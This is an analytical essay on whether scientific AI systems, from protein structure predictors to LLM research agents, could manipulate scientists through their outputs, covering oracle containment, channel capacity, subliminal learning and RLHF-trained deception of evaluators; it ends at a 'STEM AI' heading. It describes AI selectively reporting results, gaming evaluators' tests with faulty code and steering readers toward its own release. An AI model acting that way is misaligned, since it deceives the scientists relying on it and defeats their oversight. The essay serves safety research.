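# Could a scientific AI manipulate scientists through its outputs alone?

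## The claim, the systems it concerns and the five things it assumes

A scientific AI is an AI system built to produce scientific results. Some do one narrow task, such as predicting a protein's shape, while others read papers, analyse data and write up their findings. Several writers on AI risk have argued that such a system could steer the scientists who use it through its results alone, without a network connection or control of laboratory equipment. People act on scientific results, so whatever shapes those results also affects what people do, and a capable enough system could in principle exploit that.

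How far the argument holds depends on the system. A structure predictor, near one end of the range, returns coordinates and confidence scores, while a research agent, near the other end, also returns prose, including reasons the reader should believe it.

### What a structure predictor takes in and puts out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape from the amino-acid sequence.

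Users have to supply only the protein's sequence, according to *AlphaFold2 inputs and outputs*, a guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which runs the public database of predictions with DeepMind. The software then searches for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up by position in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. Two positions that tend to mutate together across many species often touch in the folded protein, so the alignment provides indirect evidence of the protein's shape.

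A neural network processes this evidence in two stages. First, in 48 successive blocks, it passes information back and forth between the alignment and a second table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. Then it builds the shape by moving and rotating the amino acids, which all start at the same point as separate rigid pieces, until they form a backbone with side chains. It feeds the result back into itself a few times to refine it.

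DeepMind trained the network mainly on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. The training loss (the number that training reduces) measures how far each predicted atom lies from its true position when the predicted and true structures are aligned on each amino acid in turn, with a cap on each distance. To get more training data, Jumper and colleagues had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a fresh network on those and the archive together.

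The output is a file of atomic coordinates with confidence scores. The best known score is pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). For each amino acid, the network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the distances around it would match an experimental structure. A small dedicated part of the network learned to make this estimate from proteins with known structures. *Fold or flop* lists the usual bands as very high (90 and above), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). Jumper and colleagues tested pLDDT on 10,795 protein chains newer than any in the training set and found a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy it estimates.

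Because pLDDT is local, a protein with two lobes can score above 90 nearly everywhere even when the predicted angle between the lobes is wrong. The predicted aligned error covers that case. The University of Virginia's *Confidence Metrics* page defines it as the expected error in the position of amino acid X when the predicted and true structures are aligned on amino acid Y, so it is a grid with a number for every pair. The successor system, AlphaFold 3, returns five candidate structures by default and a pLDDT for every atom, according to EMBL-EBI. Like its predecessor, it provides no written explanation.

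### What a research agent takes in and puts out

A research agent has a language model at its centre, and developers train that model in stages. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, which includes novels, advertisements and arguments as well as scientific papers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers, a separate model learns to predict their approval, and developers train the language model to score well on that prediction. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this method as tuning a model to maximise human approval. Developers also reward success on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes a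 set of tests.

Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools. Some of the text it produces goes to other programs as commands to search a database, run a script or call a structure predictor. The results come back as text for the model to read, and the process repeats until the model writes its report. An agent can therefore give a reader AlphaFold's coordinates along with several pages of its own commentary.

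That report can contain almost anything that can be put into text, code and figures. It may rank hypotheses, recommend an experiment, or give reasons for leaving out a data set. A structure file gives its reader an answer with an error estimate, while an agent's report also emphasizes some points over others, presents an argument, and often proposes what to do next.

### How far scientists use them

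Protein structure prediction is now a standard tool in biology. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered over 260 million predictions in September 2026. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, reported that about 4.5 million people had used its website. Other major databases and molecular viewers include the predictions, so many biologists see them without visiting the site. Randolph reported in August 2026, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind had dissolved the team that made AlphaFold, but the database and the prediction server remain open. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, described a rival system, ESMFold2, from the Biohub institute in California, and its atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub's researchers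 also used ESMFold2 to design new proteins, made some of them in the laboratory, and found that a high proportion worked as predicted.

Language models have spread even more widely, though the evidence comes mostly from the companies that sell them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. It also found that scientists use language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and data in a particular field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. But scientists looking for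 a research direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. According to OpenAI's public summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of them used it to develop research ideas.

Those 1,819 people had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The surveys also count any use of a language model, even polishing a paragraph, so the use of research agents in the full sense must be lower. Still, the finding about research directions matters here, because a system that proposes what to study has some influence over science before it produces any result.

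### Where the argument comes from

Much of the theory concerns a hypothetical AI called an oracle, which its owners allow to affect the world only by answering questions. The aim is to let them consult a powerful AI safely even if it might be dangerous. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly confined oracle can still affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently knowledgeable and skilled oracle, they write, might trick or convince its controllers into giving it more control, with feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail as possible means. They add that its answers might also change the world in subtle ways that eventually lead to its release.

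In their simple formal model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Nearly every output ends the episode with an ordinary reward, but at least one, which they label *e*, leads by some route to the oracle's escape and earns the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward picks *e*. In the rest of the paper, they design two oracles that would not. One bases its answers on the case where nobody reads them, and the other can choose only from a short list of safe answers.

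A related argument appears in a September 2021 written conversation between the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ngo suggested that some uses of advanced AI seemed less dangerous because they involved solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." He added that if a powerful unaligned mind (one whose goals conflict with its makers' goals) has outputs that can start dangerous causal chains, it makes no difference whether the programmers have labelled its task "intellectual problems".

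Taken alone, the quoted sentence is true even of a thermometer, since a parent who sees a reading of 39°C may send a child to bed. The argument depends on the conditional that follows it, about a powerful mind with conflicting goals whose outputs can set off something dangerous. Yudkowsky also distinguished between kinds of intellectual work. Earlier in the exchange, he had put modelling human psychology in great detail among the more dangerous things to ask of an AI, more dangerous than engineering. When Ngo asked about mathematics, Yudkowsky replied that he would be extremely interested in an AI that could save the world just by proving theorems, without needing to explain them to humans. They then disputed whether an AI can be skilled at science without having the dangerous skills, which is a question about what systems learn.

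The worry extends to systems that are not meant to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper still adds safeguards against the system influencing the world through its predictions, and gives the example of an election forecast that changes the result.

The claim covers two possible catastrophes. In the first, readers come to trust the system and give it more control, such as internet access, authority over a laboratory, or fewer restrictions. In the second, the system stays confined, but people carry out a plan or build a design whose harm they cannot see. Armstrong and O'Rourke concentrate on the first, which is more familiar. The second deserves at least as much attention for a scientific AI, because scientists want such a system to give them plans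 to carry out and designs to build.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence, in the widest sense, is any change an output causes in people's decisions, intended or not. A correct protein structure influences a chemist who drops a project because of it. Persuasion is influence that works by changing what a reader believes, and good evidence persuades. Neither can be the thing to fear, because almost everything a useful scientific AI does is influence, and most of that influence is persuasion.

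Carroll and colleagues reviewed the attempts to say what manipulation adds, and sorted them along four criteria.

The first is incentive, which a system has if influencing people would raise its reward in training. More exactly, the incentive exists if a causal diagram contains a path from the system's action, through a change in the person, to the reward. An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to exploit the path. It is not strictly necessary either, because a randomly initialised system has a minute chance of behaving manipulatively.

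Requiring intent is meant to separate systematic patterns from such accidents. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status, and they concede that nobody agrees on how to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it but does not agree.

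Harm, the last criterion, is the hardest to define because people disagree about which changes are bad. A program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster is designed to change those pupils and is useful only if it does.

A scientific AI manipulates a reader when its outputs, selected for their effect on the reader, influence the reader in a way they do not see and would not accept. The selection can come from training, which creates an incentive, or from the system's own planning at the time, which involves intent. The definition uses whether the reader would accept the influence as a proxy for whether it is harmful. For example, a pupil who asks for help with mathematics accepts the influence, but a chemist would not accept a report that an agent had tuned to win approval. Persuasion and manipulation overlap under these definitions, since a manipulative output may well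 work by changing beliefs.

Covertness alone is not enough to define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that how little people understand a system might serve as a proxy for covertness. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that no human knows the principles AlphaFold uses to derive its structures. By that proxy, AlphaFold would be among the most covert systems in science, yet its opacity is not evidence that anything selected its outputs for their effect on biologists. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies incentive, intent and covertness to European law, calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but cautions that relying on it backfires in some cases.

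Manipulation also doesn't require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells the friend about recent crashes that really happened. A scientific agent would be doing the same if it ran twenty analyses and reported only the three most likely to please, describing each accurately.

### The five assumptions

With the terms fixed, the claim that a scientific AI could do serious harm by manipulation comes apart into five assumptions.

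1. *Channel.* The output channel, meaning everything the system can deliver to its readers (format, ranking and confidence scores included), has room for an output that would lead them to do harm.
2. *Knowledge.* The system contains a human model: information that lets it predict how people judge or react.
3. *Selection.* Something, in training or while the system runs, picks outputs for their effect on readers.
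4. *Uptake.* Readers accept the output and act on it.
5. *Missed check.* No independent check stops them in time. A check is independent if it relies neither on the system's own account nor on a judgement that the system has been fitted to please.

If all five assumptions hold, the system does harm by manipulation. If any one fails, there is no reason, on this argument, to expect such harm, though the system may do damage in other ways. Channel, knowledge and selection concern the machine and its training, while uptake and missed check concern the people around it and how they work.

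Armstrong and O'Rourke stipulate all five assumptions in their model. They treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, which supplies the knowledge, and give it the goal of escape, which supplies the selection. They also assume that at least one available output would eventually bring about its release, which covers the channel, the uptake and the missed check. They say it is unclear how easy it is to manipulate humans through answers, and that they assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. That is a sound way to design a safeguard, but it leaves open how likely the harm is for any particular system, so the model is not evidence that AlphaFold might be planning to manipulate anyone. Yudkowsky's sentence about outputs and outcomes supports only the assumption about the channel, and only partly, since an output can have effects without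 being able to have terrible ones.

### Without knowledge and selection, what remains is honest error

Channel, uptake and missed check can hold even when a system has no human model and nothing picks its outputs for their effect on anyone. It is common for such a system to produce an error that people believe and nobody catches.

The AlphaFold database supplies examples. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, compared its 20,504 full-length human structures with the June 2025 release of UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, and found that 631 of them, about 3%, conflicted with it. DeepMind had made the predictions from the catalogue as it stood in April 2021, and the catalogue had changed since then. The database has since been updated to a 2025 release. Other errors lie in the predictions themselves. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable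 hypotheses* reports that even predictions with very high confidence differ from the experimental models in the Protein Data Bank by about twice as much as two good experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms differ from each other. AlphaFold 2 leaves out bound molecules, ions and the surrounding conditions, which the true shape often depends on.

Errors like these influence scientists but do not manipulate them. Zakharova observes that most scientists who use an AlphaFold structure take it from the database and build further models on it without first testing it by experiment. In drug discovery, laboratory testing comes much later, and only for the few molecules that pass the computational steps. A group can lose months to a wrong structure, which is a good reason to check structures.

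Honest and manipulative errors tend to occur in different places, which matters when deciding how to check results. Honest errors come from the subject matter, such as an outdated sequence or a missing ion, and do not depend on who is reading or what that person will test. Some of them occur where people look, and people learn from those. Transformer, a publication on AI, pointed out in August 2026 that structure prediction went so well partly because scientists already had tools to check the answers. Errors selected for getting past the reader would be concentrated where the reader does not look. A good record of catching honest errors is therefore weak evidence that the same checks would catch manipulation.

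Some cases fall in between. Carroll and colleagues cite an observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and suggest that raters may have approved mistaken answers because of the authoritative tone, which training then reinforced. If that is right, training selected for an effect on readers, though the system had no plan and perhaps, at first, not much of a model of people. Whether to call this manipulation is partly a matter of taste, but it meets the definition above, because training selected the tone for its effect on raters, who did not notice the effect and would have objected if they had. The case also shows that selection can create knowledge, since a system trained on approval holds, in some form, information about what people approve of.

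### When the harm comes from what people build

Most discussion of oracles imagines the machine persuading someone in conversation. In science, an AI could cause harm with much less conversation. A researcher asks for a design, the system supplies one, and people build it. The built object, which could be a program, a machine part or a new material, does what the researcher asked for but also does something else that causes harm.

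Persuasion plays a small part here. The reader has to believe that the design is worth building, but they already wanted a design when they asked, and a file of specifications with no commentary might be enough. Shortening or removing the prose would do little to block this route, though it would do much to block flattery or a misleading argument.

The five assumptions still apply, but their relative importance changes. The system mostly needs knowledge of the physical world, though it must also know which tests people will run before they use the object. People will readily use it, so success depends almost entirely on their tests missing the problem. Ordinary testing is prone to this because people test whether an object does what they wanted and seldom test for everything else it might do.

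Selection separates manipulation from accident on this route too. A system that searches for designs that score well on a stated goal may well return one with a bad side effect if the score ignores side effects. That is a familiar engineering failure, since no one selected the design to escape its builders' notice. It would count as manipulation if something favoured designs because their harm would escape the builders' tests. Ordinary use of a structure predictor is fairly far from this, since the user supplies the sequence and the predictor proposes nothing to build. It comes closer when people put the predictor inside a search for new designs, as Biohub's researchers did, because the search then makes some of the choices.

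### How the probabilities combine

Since all five assumptions must hold together, the chance of harm is a product. Writing C, K, S, U and M for channel, knowledge, selection, uptake and missed check, and reading the upright bar as "given",

P(harm) = P(C) × P(K | C) × P(S | C, K) × P(U | C, K, S) × P(M | C, K, S, U).

This example uses invented figures for a research agent. Channel is 0.95 because the agent's prose can convey nearly anything, and knowledge is 0.9 because the agent learned from human writing. Selection for effect on readers, in a form that could do serious harm, is 0.2. If scientists act on half of the agent's recommendations, and one mistaken recommendation in ten gets past every check, the product is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.9%.

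That answer is wrong even if every figure that went into it is right. The last two figures, uptake and missed check, came from experience with ordinary outputs. The formula needs the rates at which readers act on an output and checks miss it when the system knows how readers judge and something has picked the output to affect them. Both rates should be higher under those conditions. If uptake rises to 0.8 and missed check to 0.6, the product is about 8%, more than nine times the original answer. Treating the five assumptions as independent ignores this increase and makes a long chain of assumptions look safer than it is.

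General ability also links the assumptions. A more capable agent will tend to know more about people, find better ways to exploit a flawed reward, and write reports that are harder to fault, so several of the factors rise together. Dependence between the factors can also work in the reader's favour. A chemist may readily accept a suggestion because an experiment is booked for the following week, and high uptake then goes with a low chance of a missed check. The jump from 0.1 to 0.6 depends on the checks relying on a reader's judgement. If the check is a measurement that the system cannot affect, skill at pleasing readers does not help the system pass it, and the figure need not rise nearly so far.

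The formula also treats manipulation as a single trial. Channel, knowledge and selection hold or fail once for a given system, but uptake and missed check are tested again with each reader. With thousands of users, manipulation has thousands of chances to succeed. Each user also has a chance to catch it, and if one does and tells the others, the remaining trials may never happen.

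## What the outputs can carry

The channel assumption holds for a system if it can deliver something that would lead its readers to do harm. Evaluators can test this by listing everything the system delivers and asking which of a reader's decisions each item might change. An item that changes no decision poses no risk, however much data it contains.

### Listing what a system delivers

AlphaFold Server, the public website for AlphaFold 3, returns a fixed set of files for each job. EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server* lists five structures, two files of confidence scores for each structure, a copy of the user's input, and the terms of use. The results page displays only the top-ranked structure, and users have to download a zip file to see the other four.

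The coordinates can change which part of a protein a biologist alters, or where a chemist tries to fit a drug. The confidence scores can change whether anyone tests the prediction before relying on it. One of these scores, the lowest predicted aligned error between two chains, tends to track whether the chains bind. A laboratory with fifty possible partners for a protein may therefore use it to pick the few it tests. The ranking determines which of the five structures most users see.

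The network has little freedom in that ranking, because a published formula turns its scores into an order:

ranking score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Here pTM is the estimated accuracy of the whole structure, and ipTM is the estimated accuracy of the contacts between chains. Disorder is the fraction of the structure with no fixed shape, and clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In EMBL-EBI's sample file, both accuracy scores are 0.91, disorder is 0.18 and there is no clash, which gives 0.91 + 0.09 = 1.00, the same as the score in the file. Any user can repeat this sum, but that checks only the last step, because the accuracy scores still come from the network.

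The list is longer for a research agent. It includes figures, where the range of an axis can make the same difference look large or trivial and so change whether a reader thinks an effect is worth pursuing. It also includes prose, which can affect almost any decision, and omissions, which are the hardest to list because the reader never sees them. Readers can find omissions by asking what the agent had available and did not pass on, such as failed runs, excluded data and rejected candidates.

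### Counting the choices

Information theory measures in bits how much information a channel can carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such answers can single out one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. In general, an answer chosen from N options carries at most log₂ N bits. Choosing one of ten drug candidates therefore carries at most about 3.3 bits, and ranking all ten carries at most about 21.8, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders.

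These figures are maximums, since readers learn less from an answer they can predict. If a chemist is 91% sure which of ten candidates the system will choose, and gives each of the others a 1% chance, the choice carries only about 0.7 bits.

The same arithmetic applies to omissions. Suppose an agent screens a thousand molecules and returns a ranked list of the best ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, so that choice carries 78 bits, and their order adds another 22. More than three-quarters of the information in the list therefore comes from which molecules the agent included and which it left out.

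As a safeguard, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose limiting how many bits an oracle can output. In their *low-bandwidth oracle*, people write a list of permitted answers after concluding that none could lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle can only pick from the list. The strictest version answers yes or no. For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes the yes-or-no restriction as one of several proposed controls. Another is to reset the oracle after each question so that it cannot manipulate a user over a long exchange.

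Resetting matters because small answers add up. A laboratory that has an agent choose one of ten options every working day receives about 830 bits a year. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle's reward depend only on its current answer, and they warn against splitting a large question into small ones. In their example, people trust messages of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. Splitting the question this way is safe only if they can verify the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second. Otherwise the two oracles could produce halves that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

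### Why a short answer can still matter a great deal

Outputs that carry only a few bits rule out elaborate persuasion. English carries about one bit per character by Claude Shannon's classic estimate, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a consistent figure from language models. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the bits per character keep falling as a text gets longer, up to about 10,000 characters, because the earlier text makes the next character easier to predict. At one bit per character, choosing one of ten candidates carries about as much information as three letters of English, which is too little for a misleading argument, and ranking all ten carries about as much as twenty-two letters.

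A short answer can still have serious consequences, because people decide what will follow from each option before the system answers. "Yes" is one bit, whether the question is about the colour of a crystal or the safety of a drug that thousands of patients will take. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a yes-or-no oracle safe because neither answer is likely to let it escape. That is a reasonable argument about escape, but it is much less reassuring if the danger is that people will build or swallow something harmful, since the question already names the thing and people can approve it on the basis of a single word.

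The number of bits in the system's output does limit how far it can raise the odds of a bad outcome. Suppose people wrote the list of ten candidates, and each candidate has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that their tests would miss. A random choice would be defective 1% of the time. A system that could recognise the defects, and chose a defective candidate whenever the list contained one, would succeed 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of the time. A choice from N options can make a bad outcome at most N times as likely as a random choice would, so each extra bit at most doubles the risk. With a thousand candidates, the limit gives no protection, because the list almost certainly contains a defective one.

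*Contest*, a 2019 call for safe questions to put to an oracle, suggests asking a low-bandwidth oracle which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The answer carries only 20 bits, but nobody could vet a list of a million projects. One commenter pointed out that if a disaster that would benefit the oracle were approaching, and one of the options would prevent it, the oracle could recommend a different option. Vetting would not solve this problem, because every option might be harmless in itself and the harm would come from passing over the one that was needed.

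The limit on the odds also assumes that people wrote the options. A system that designs a protein of 300 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, gives an answer of up to 1,300 bits, chosen from a set too large for anyone to inspect. This is another reason to treat protein design separately from structure prediction.

### Capacity that nobody reads

A structure file can carry far more information than a ranked list, but most of that information has no effect on the person who opens the file. A protein of 300 amino acids has 900 coordinates, counting only the central backbone atom of each amino acid. The Protein Data Bank's format records each coordinate to 0.001 ångström (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), according to wwPDB's *PDB FORMAT Version 2.3*. Biologists know the positions far less precisely. Staniscia and Yu (2023), in *Image-centric compression of protein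 structures improves space savings*, cite an experimental uncertainty of more than 0.2 Å and round to 0.1 Å, which they say generally preserves the essential structure. Kim, Mirdita and Steinegger (2023), in *Foldcomp*, accept an error of 0.08 Å along the backbone when they compress AlphaFold's predictions.

Suppose each coordinate could move by up to 0.1 Å in either direction without any biologist objecting. Each could then take 201 values and carry 7.65 bits, so all 900 could carry about 6,900 bits. The true figure for these atoms is lower because bonded atoms must stay a nearly fixed distance apart. Counting the remaining atoms would raise the total.

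At one bit per character, 6,900 bits could encode more than a thousand words of English, enough for an argument if anyone could read it. But a biologist looks at a drawing of the protein, in which a tenth of an ångström is invisible, and the file behind the drawing is a long list of numbers such as 31.132 and 16.439. Small variations in those numbers cannot flatter anyone or give them a reason to do anything. Biologists do see the protein's shape, but a system that misled them through the shape would have to get wrong something that an experiment can measure.

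Programs, however, read every decimal place. If a laboratory feeds the structure into software that scores how well drug candidates fit it, a small shift in the structure might change the scores that people act on. The inventory should therefore include the programs that receive an output and what each passes on to a person.

### Number sequences that change other models

Language models can pick up traits from data even when people can't see those traits in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the design of that study and repeat part of it.

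Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, either through an instruction (to love owls, for example) or through extra training. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and keep only the replies that consist entirely of properly formatted numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the model the teacher was made from, on those replies. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. Finally, the researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

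*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also passed on broad misbehaviour through numbers, even after they removed those with bad associations. Gisler and colleagues then replaced the numbers with faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. Training a student on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, dolphins and eagles.

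Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the general result in Qwen, a model with public weights. They trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Using single digits strengthened the effect, although they had expected shorter numbers to weaken it by leaving less room for a signal. A single digit carries at most 3.3 bits, enough to pick one of ten candidates, but the student trains on 10,000 sequences of up to ten digits each, which can carry up to 330,000 bits in total.

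The effect was nearly absent in Ministral, another model they tested, and in Qwen it reversed for elephants, dogs and tigers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights (a method called LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. The opening instructions also mattered. One of their students mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when these instructions matched those from its training, and in 13% when the researchers left them blank. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%.

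Where the conditions hold, the trait can last through several generations of students. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten students, each on numbers generated by the one before, and the share of answers mentioning owls fell from 56% at the first student to 21% at the tenth. They picked two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain may preserve the trait less well. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight further kinds of task, though in one of them a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

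*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why number sequences mostly fail to carry a trait between different base models. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, and because the student began as a copy of the teacher, the shift produces the same trait. In an unrelated model, the same numbers are not linked to that trait.

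There are exceptions for other kinds of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can reach different models through carefully selected preference data, meaning pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed from one model to another through only the scores the first gave the second's answers, but the experimenters detected no transfer when the two were built on different models.

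Subliminal learning is no evidence that a structure file could carry a hidden message to its human reader. The student model changes because training adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher over thousands of examples, and in the number experiments this works because the two models started out identical. A biologist who reads 845, 778, 982 is not trained this way and did not start out identical to the teacher, so she will not pick up its preference for owls. But subliminal learning does matter to a laboratory that trains one model on another's outputs, or has one model grade another, because the second model may bring the trait into what it tells people.

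### Four output formats compared

All four common formats can do some harm, since even a bare set of coordinates can send a project in the wrong direction. They differ in which of the reader's decisions they can influence. The table is based on what each format contains, not on experiments with readers.

| Format | What the reader takes in | What it lets a system do to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | A shape | Misdirect work that depends on the shape. It cannot give reasons or tell the reader how far to trust it. |
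| Ranked list | An order, often just the top few items | Steer time and money towards some options and hide others by ranking them low or leaving them out. |
| Result with confidence | A result and a measure of how far to trust it | Discourage a test with a high score, or get a sound result thrown away with a low one. |
| Result with prose | A result, an argument and usually a proposal | Do any of the above, and also supply reasons, answer objections in advance, and suit the case to a particular reader. |

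Confidence scores influence scientists more than their size suggests. A reader who looks only at which of pLDDT's four bands a protein falls into gets at most two bits from the score. Those two bits may decide whether anyone runs an experiment, so they bear directly on the missed-check assumption. A ranking mostly affects what people do first, and they discover that it is wrong only if someone tests the items near the bottom.

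An agent that calls AlphaFold can combine all four formats, and its prose can change how the reader treats the other three. For example, the agent can attribute a low confidence score to a harmless flexible loop, or recommend a test that the result is sure to pass. Either might be sound, but a reader who has only the agent's report can't tell.

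## Whether the system knows anything about its readers

A system with no model of humans could get a harmful output past its readers only by luck. AlphaFold 2 probably has almost no such model because it learned from protein sequences and structures, whereas a research agent has a detailed one because it learned from human writing. The knowledge assumption therefore separates the two more sharply than the channel assumption did, although some 2026 systems fold proteins inside a language model and fall in between.

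### The independent-audit argument

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety, urged AI safety researchers to put more work into systems that have no human model.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and it returns sensible-looking designs with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should then use it for the real city depends heavily on whether the AI models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the AI may have tailored the design to win the engineers' approval, and the engineers have no other measure of quality to check it against.

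They call this problem "less independent audits". A model of humans increases the mutual information between the outputs and the judgement meant to test them, so each reveals more about the other. They compare it to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers, where a higher score shows less about whether the student knows the subject.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of a system's designs are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to a reviewer. The probability that a good-looking design really is good is

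P(good | looks good) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + *f* × 0.8),

where *f* is the share of bad designs that look good. If *f* is 10%, the result is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If the system has learned the reviewer's habits and *f* is 60%, the result is 0.18 / 0.66, or 27%. The reviewer's approval then adds very little to the 20% they started with.

The reviewer would also find the second system more impressive. They would approve 66% of its designs and only 26% of the first system's, although both produce the same number of good ones. Adding another reviewer with the same habits would not help much, because both reviewers would tend to be fooled by the same designs.

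Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured an effect of this kind. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a small language model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer. People accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards, while the share of answers that were correct hardly changed. If *f* rises from 41.0% to 65.1%, the probability that an approved design is good falls from about 35% to about 26%.

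In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues had the model write programs. Their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and it made fewer of the mistakes that people commonly look for. This behavior reflects a very limited model of human evaluators, but it was enough to raise the share of faulty programs that people accepted by 18 percentage points. The AI models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures may not carry over to a laboratory.

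A system's knowledge of its readers would not by itself raise *f* from 10% to 60%. A system could predict a reviewer perfectly and still produce honest designs if its training rewarded only how well the trains ran. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the training rewarded a stand-in for approval. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is strongest when a system both models people and is rewarded for their approval.

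### How close modelling people is to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about developers' mistakes. A first attempt at an advanced AI may differ slightly from its design, so they want every system close to the intended one to be safe too. But they write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict which mistakes people will make, or which loopholes they will overlook, needs only a small change to exploit them. Their toy example is an error that flips the sign of a system's objective. The result is much less frightening if the objective was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy human preferences.

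They offer no way to measure this closeness, which makes the claim hard to test. Garrabrant made it more precise about two years later, in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He said that what matters is how hard it is for someone looking inside a system to tell acceptable thinking from unacceptable thinking. He thought people might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw almost no hope of telling whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. On this view, a ban on all human models is easier to enforce than a ban on misusing them.

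### STEM AI

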